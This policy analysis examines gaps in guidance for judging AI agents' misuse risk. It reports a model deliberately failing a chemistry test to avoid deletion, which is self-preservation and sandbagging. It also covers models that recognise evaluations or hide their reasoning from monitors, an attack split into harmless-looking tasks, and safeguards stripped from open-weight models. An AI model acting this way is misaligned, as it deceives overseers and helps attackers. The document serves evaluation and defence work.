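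In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier by helping claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, prove that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the rival would have to bring its negligence claim under national rules, which differ between member states.

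## Which kinds of agent misuse does no guidance cover well?

Liability rules decide who pays after someone has used an agent to cause harm. To prevent the harm, companies have to judge beforehand how dangerous an agent could be, and official guidance in North America, Europe and Asia leaves much the same six gaps in how they do it. Ranked by how much each could change a decision to deploy an agent, they are:

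1. Evaluators test one configuration, and other people later add better tools or a bigger computing budget.
2. Few public documents specify what result is too dangerous.
3. Anyone can alter an open-weight agent after release.
4. A user can divide a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks.
5. Models may recognise a test, or write down less of their reasoning.
6. Companies and governments seldom pool data on real misuse.

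This ranking is a judgement, and it depends on the decision being made. For example, a company about to publish a model's weights should worry most about what others will do to them, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

### Tools and budgets added after a test

*More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes running the same models on cyber tasks with different limits on how much text they could process. For the newest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, measured in expert working time) from roughly 2 hours to 14. An evaluator using the smaller limit could therefore underestimate what an attacker using the larger one could do.

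Tests with a low token limit miss the most worrying abilities first, because long tasks take more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a high limit than older ones do. Over the past year, frontier models appeared to improve about 60% faster when tested with the 50-million-token limit than with the smaller one.

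More computing doesn't improve agents' performance on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks agents benefit most on tasks where they can check their own work, for example by running code. Hacking is such a task, since an agent can try out an exploit to see whether it works.

There is less evidence on tools and scaffolds than on budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which gives detailed results from the international network's joint test of agents, reports that evaluators removed some of the scaffold's tools from two models. Performance fell only slightly because the agents usually found simple workarounds. However, they used more tokens, and one struggled without a command line. techUK, summarising AISI's findings up to December 2025, reports that better scaffolding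 consistently improved results on cyber tasks. Neither finding gives evaluators a general figure to add to a score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) observes that researchers have usually treated the scaffold as "an instrument rather than the object of study".

By contrast, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a large study of six leading models in four configurations, found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety once the questions had the same format. Multiple-choice questions on their own gave a misleading picture. But the study measured safety rather than capability, and a scaffold could leave a model's refusals unchanged while making the model much better at the tasks it accepts.

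Guidance from the EU, the United States and Singapore covers a careful developer's own products fairly well, but it doesn't cover a small firm that connects a model to new tools without telling the developer. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to match the scaffolds and effort they expect from attackers, and to update their reports if new tools undermine their conclusions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse draft recommends an allowance for later improvements, and Singapore's IMDA advises a new review when a tool changes. None of these provisions includes a minimum budget.

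AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would have evaluators check whether a model has stopped completing harder tasks as the budget grows. Until that work is finished, a company can at least publish the model's score at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. This gap ranks first because closing it can turn a reassuring result into an alarming one without any change to the model.

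### Results without a limit

Even a company that measures its agent's potential for misuse perfectly still has to decide what result should stop a release, and the public limits mostly concern other risks.

| Rule or document | Who sets the limit | What the limit measures | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework for covered frontier models | National Security Agency | Cyber capability | None; classified |
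| US misuse draft (AI 800-1, second version) | Each developer | The developer's own tolerance for risk | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Each developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | Capability, in tiers, for four kinds of risk | None in the Code |
| EU AI Act | Legislators | Computing used in training | 10²⁵ operations |
| California and New York | Legislators | Computing used in training, and revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million |
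| South Korea | Government | Computing used in training | 10²⁶ operations |
| California's definition of catastrophic risk | Legislators | Harm from one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |

The computing thresholds determine which developers have duties, and California's definition describes the kind of disaster a developer should plan for. An evaluator can't use either to decide whether an agent that breaks into 12% of practice networks is safe enough to sell.

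Developers set their own capability limits, but crossing one doesn't necessarily stop a release. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are public, although OpenAI considers them to meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Releasing them may be reasonable if their safeguards are strong, but a capability limit is useful only if the company also specifies how strong the safeguards must be once a model crosses it.

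A limit also has to specify the test conditions. Suppose a government advised against releasing any model with a cyber time horizon above 8 hours. In AISI's July results, the newest models would have been below that limit with 2.5 million tokens per task and above it with 50 million. A developer could comply by testing with fewer tokens.

Any numerical threshold that governments published now would be partly arbitrary, and developers might train their models to stay just below it. The EU's tiers avoid both problems only if the AI Office rejects weak tiers, and it isn't known to have done so yet.

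Governments could publish a few fictional cases instead of a universal number. For each case, they could give the test results, the uncertainty and the safeguards, and explain which releases they would consider unacceptable. They could also say whether a company should judge its agent by the best estimate or by the worst result that the study can't rule out.

### Open-weight agents

The time between a closed model's release and that of an equally capable open one is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. AISI estimated this gap in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and again in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The research group Epoch AI published its own cyber estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026)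 used a general index.

| Source | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general index | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, new cyber ranges | 8 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with a closed model from June |

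The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model can perform as well as other models on short exercises and still get stuck halfway through a long attack. AISI puts less weight on its July range result because it had few ranges to compare. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so the real gap may have been slightly smaller.

Open-weight models have also become much more dangerous in absolute terms. In July, a joint US–UK test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found it well behind the leaders. NIST reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack called "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leaders did so in about half of them. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its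 safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available to download in November and performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three harder ranges.

Restricting Mythos 5 to approved US organisations may have given defenders about five months before an openly available model could perform comparably on those ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, and both trail the newest closed models.

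Cheaper models also let an attacker make more attempts. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weaker model, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers report that simple methods got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods failed against protected Claude models. The paper concludes that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits if customers distrust open models, but its comparison agrees with the general pattern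 in the government tests. The exact percentage matters little because anyone with their own copy of the model can remove its safeguards.

The US misuse draft and the EU's rules deal with testing open-weight models before release. The gap is in guidance for what happens afterwards, because most official advice on permissions, approval and monitoring assumes a cooperative company is running the agent. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework did not yet cover open-source models.

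Restricting open models would also limit defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a well-staffed technology company can use a new model immediately, while a hospital running old software may get little benefit.

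The spread of open models also lowers the marginal risk of a closed agent, because it gives attackers a better alternative. A developer can honestly make that argument only by comparing its agent with an open model that attackers can already get, not one it expects next year.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Someone who wants to break into a company may ask an AI agent for a network inventory, a summary of a software flaw and a script that tests logins. Security staff ask for the same things every day. The provider might notice a pattern if one agent handles all three requests, but if they are split across several sessions, accounts or agents, each one receives only requests that look like ordinary work.

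This has already happened. Anthropic reported that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had presented its attack to Claude as a series of small, routine-looking tasks. GAO described a case from June 2026 in which several agents shared the work of developing malicious software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also predicts, though its experiments did not test this directly, that scaffolds will fragment harmful intent when information gets lost between steps. Even a user who isn't trying to hide anything could then get past a model's refusals.

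Some invented numbers show why the ability to connect requests matters so much. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is planning a break-in, and the project takes ten tasks, each three times as common among such users as among honest ones. A provider that sees one of these tasks has learned almost nothing, since the chance that the user is an attacker has risen from 0.01% to 0.03%. If it sees one user do all ten, and each task is an independent clue, the odds rise by a factor of

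3¹⁰ = 59,049

and the chance is about 86%. When ten unconnected accounts do one task each, every account stays at 0.03%.

The 86% is too high for real use because the clues are not independent. A professional security tester might do all ten tasks in an ordinary day, so the provider would still need to ask who the customer is and who owns the target. Connecting accounts also means keeping more data about honest users for longer, which conflicts with the advice to protect their privacy.

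Official guidance covers parts of the problem. The US misuse draft suggests long-term monitoring of accounts, and both IMDA and the security agencies recommend testing agents together. But a company following this advice mostly tests agents it runs itself. A provider would have to let a red team work through several accounts for days or weeks, with normal monitoring running, to find out whether its service would catch a divided project. No known official document describes such a test or how to score it.

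Even a good test would cover only one provider. An attacker can use one company's agent for research and another's for code, then finish the work on an open-weight model that nobody monitors. This gap could change a decision that relies mainly on refusals or on filters that check one request at a time. It matters less to a deployer that has blocked its agent from outside networks, because the agent then can't send its part of the work to other systems.

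### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators assume that an agent behaves in a test roughly as it would in real use. AISI's December 2026 findings make that assumption harder to defend. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of this is happening faster than the institute expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for bad behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

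OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes from the company's own experiments that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Evaluators have relied on that reasoning to find out why an agent failed and whether it failed on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test along with a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score.

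Models also consider more often whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Anthropic's own audits found that awareness of a test influenced some real choice in 43% of the same model's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

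The objection matters because the share of recognised tests limits how wrong a result could be. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 malicious requests. If it recognised 43 as tests and refused them only for that reason, it failed on 5 of the other 57. Its true failure rate would be about 9%, nearly twice the measured rate, which is bad but manageable. If it had recognised 96, only 4 requests would be evidence about real use, and the model could have failed on all 4. Anthropic's figures come from audits of general behaviour, so they don't show that its misuse tests are this unreliable. A model that considers whether something is a test also may not conclude that it is one.

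The EU Code already requires evaluators to minimise the chance that a model does badly on purpose. A high score is still informative even if the model detects signs that it is being tested, because it can't break into a network without the skill to do so. It may cheat to get that score, however, and AISI has found that every model it tested sometimes tries to cheat.

The problem is mainly with reassuring results, such as low capability scores and high refusal rates. The leading models' cyber scores are already alarming, so this gap ranks below the other testing gaps. It would rank higher for biology, where developers sometimes rely on evidence that a model can't do something. Less visible reasoning is also a smaller problem for misuse than for control incidents, because a malicious user has to give the agent instructions, which a provider can still read.

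### Data on real misuse

After releasing an agent, a company can observe how people misuse it instead of guessing. Much of this evidence stays with whoever finds it. Anthropic publishes accounts of misuse on its own service, CISA issues alerts, and the EU and California require reports of serious incidents. But these sources use different definitions, and most ordinary fraud is too small to fall under the mandatory reporting rules. The firms involved in a single incident may not share what they know with one another.

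Pooled data could answer a question that no company can answer alone, which is how much misuse everyone is missing. Suppose two providers both look for criminal groups on their services. One finds 200 and the other finds 150, and 30 groups appear on both lists. The second provider has caught 15% of the groups the first one found. If it catches the same share of all groups, the total is about

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

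Together the providers have found 320 groups and, judging by the overlap between their detections, missed about 680. This method, which biologists also use to count fish, assumes that every group uses both services and that the two companies detect groups independently. If many groups use only one service, the overlap is smaller and the estimate is too high. A rough estimate would still be better than a list of the cases someone happened to catch.

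Better data would also improve evaluations before release. AISI's example safety case relies on a guess about how many attackers would persist against safeguards that take hours to defeat, and records of banned accounts could replace part of that guess with evidence.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. These arrangements can spread urgent warnings quickly, but they don't produce regular public figures with common definitions, and the industry agreement leaves out non-members.

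Companies have understandable reasons not to share data, including customers' privacy, police investigations and the risk of a lawsuit. Aviation and cybersecurity organisations handle similar concerns by removing names before they share reports. This gap ranks last because shared data would rarely stop a particular launch. It would mostly change later decisions, such as whether to tighten the safeguards on an agent already in use, and show whether companies' pre-release estimates were accurate.
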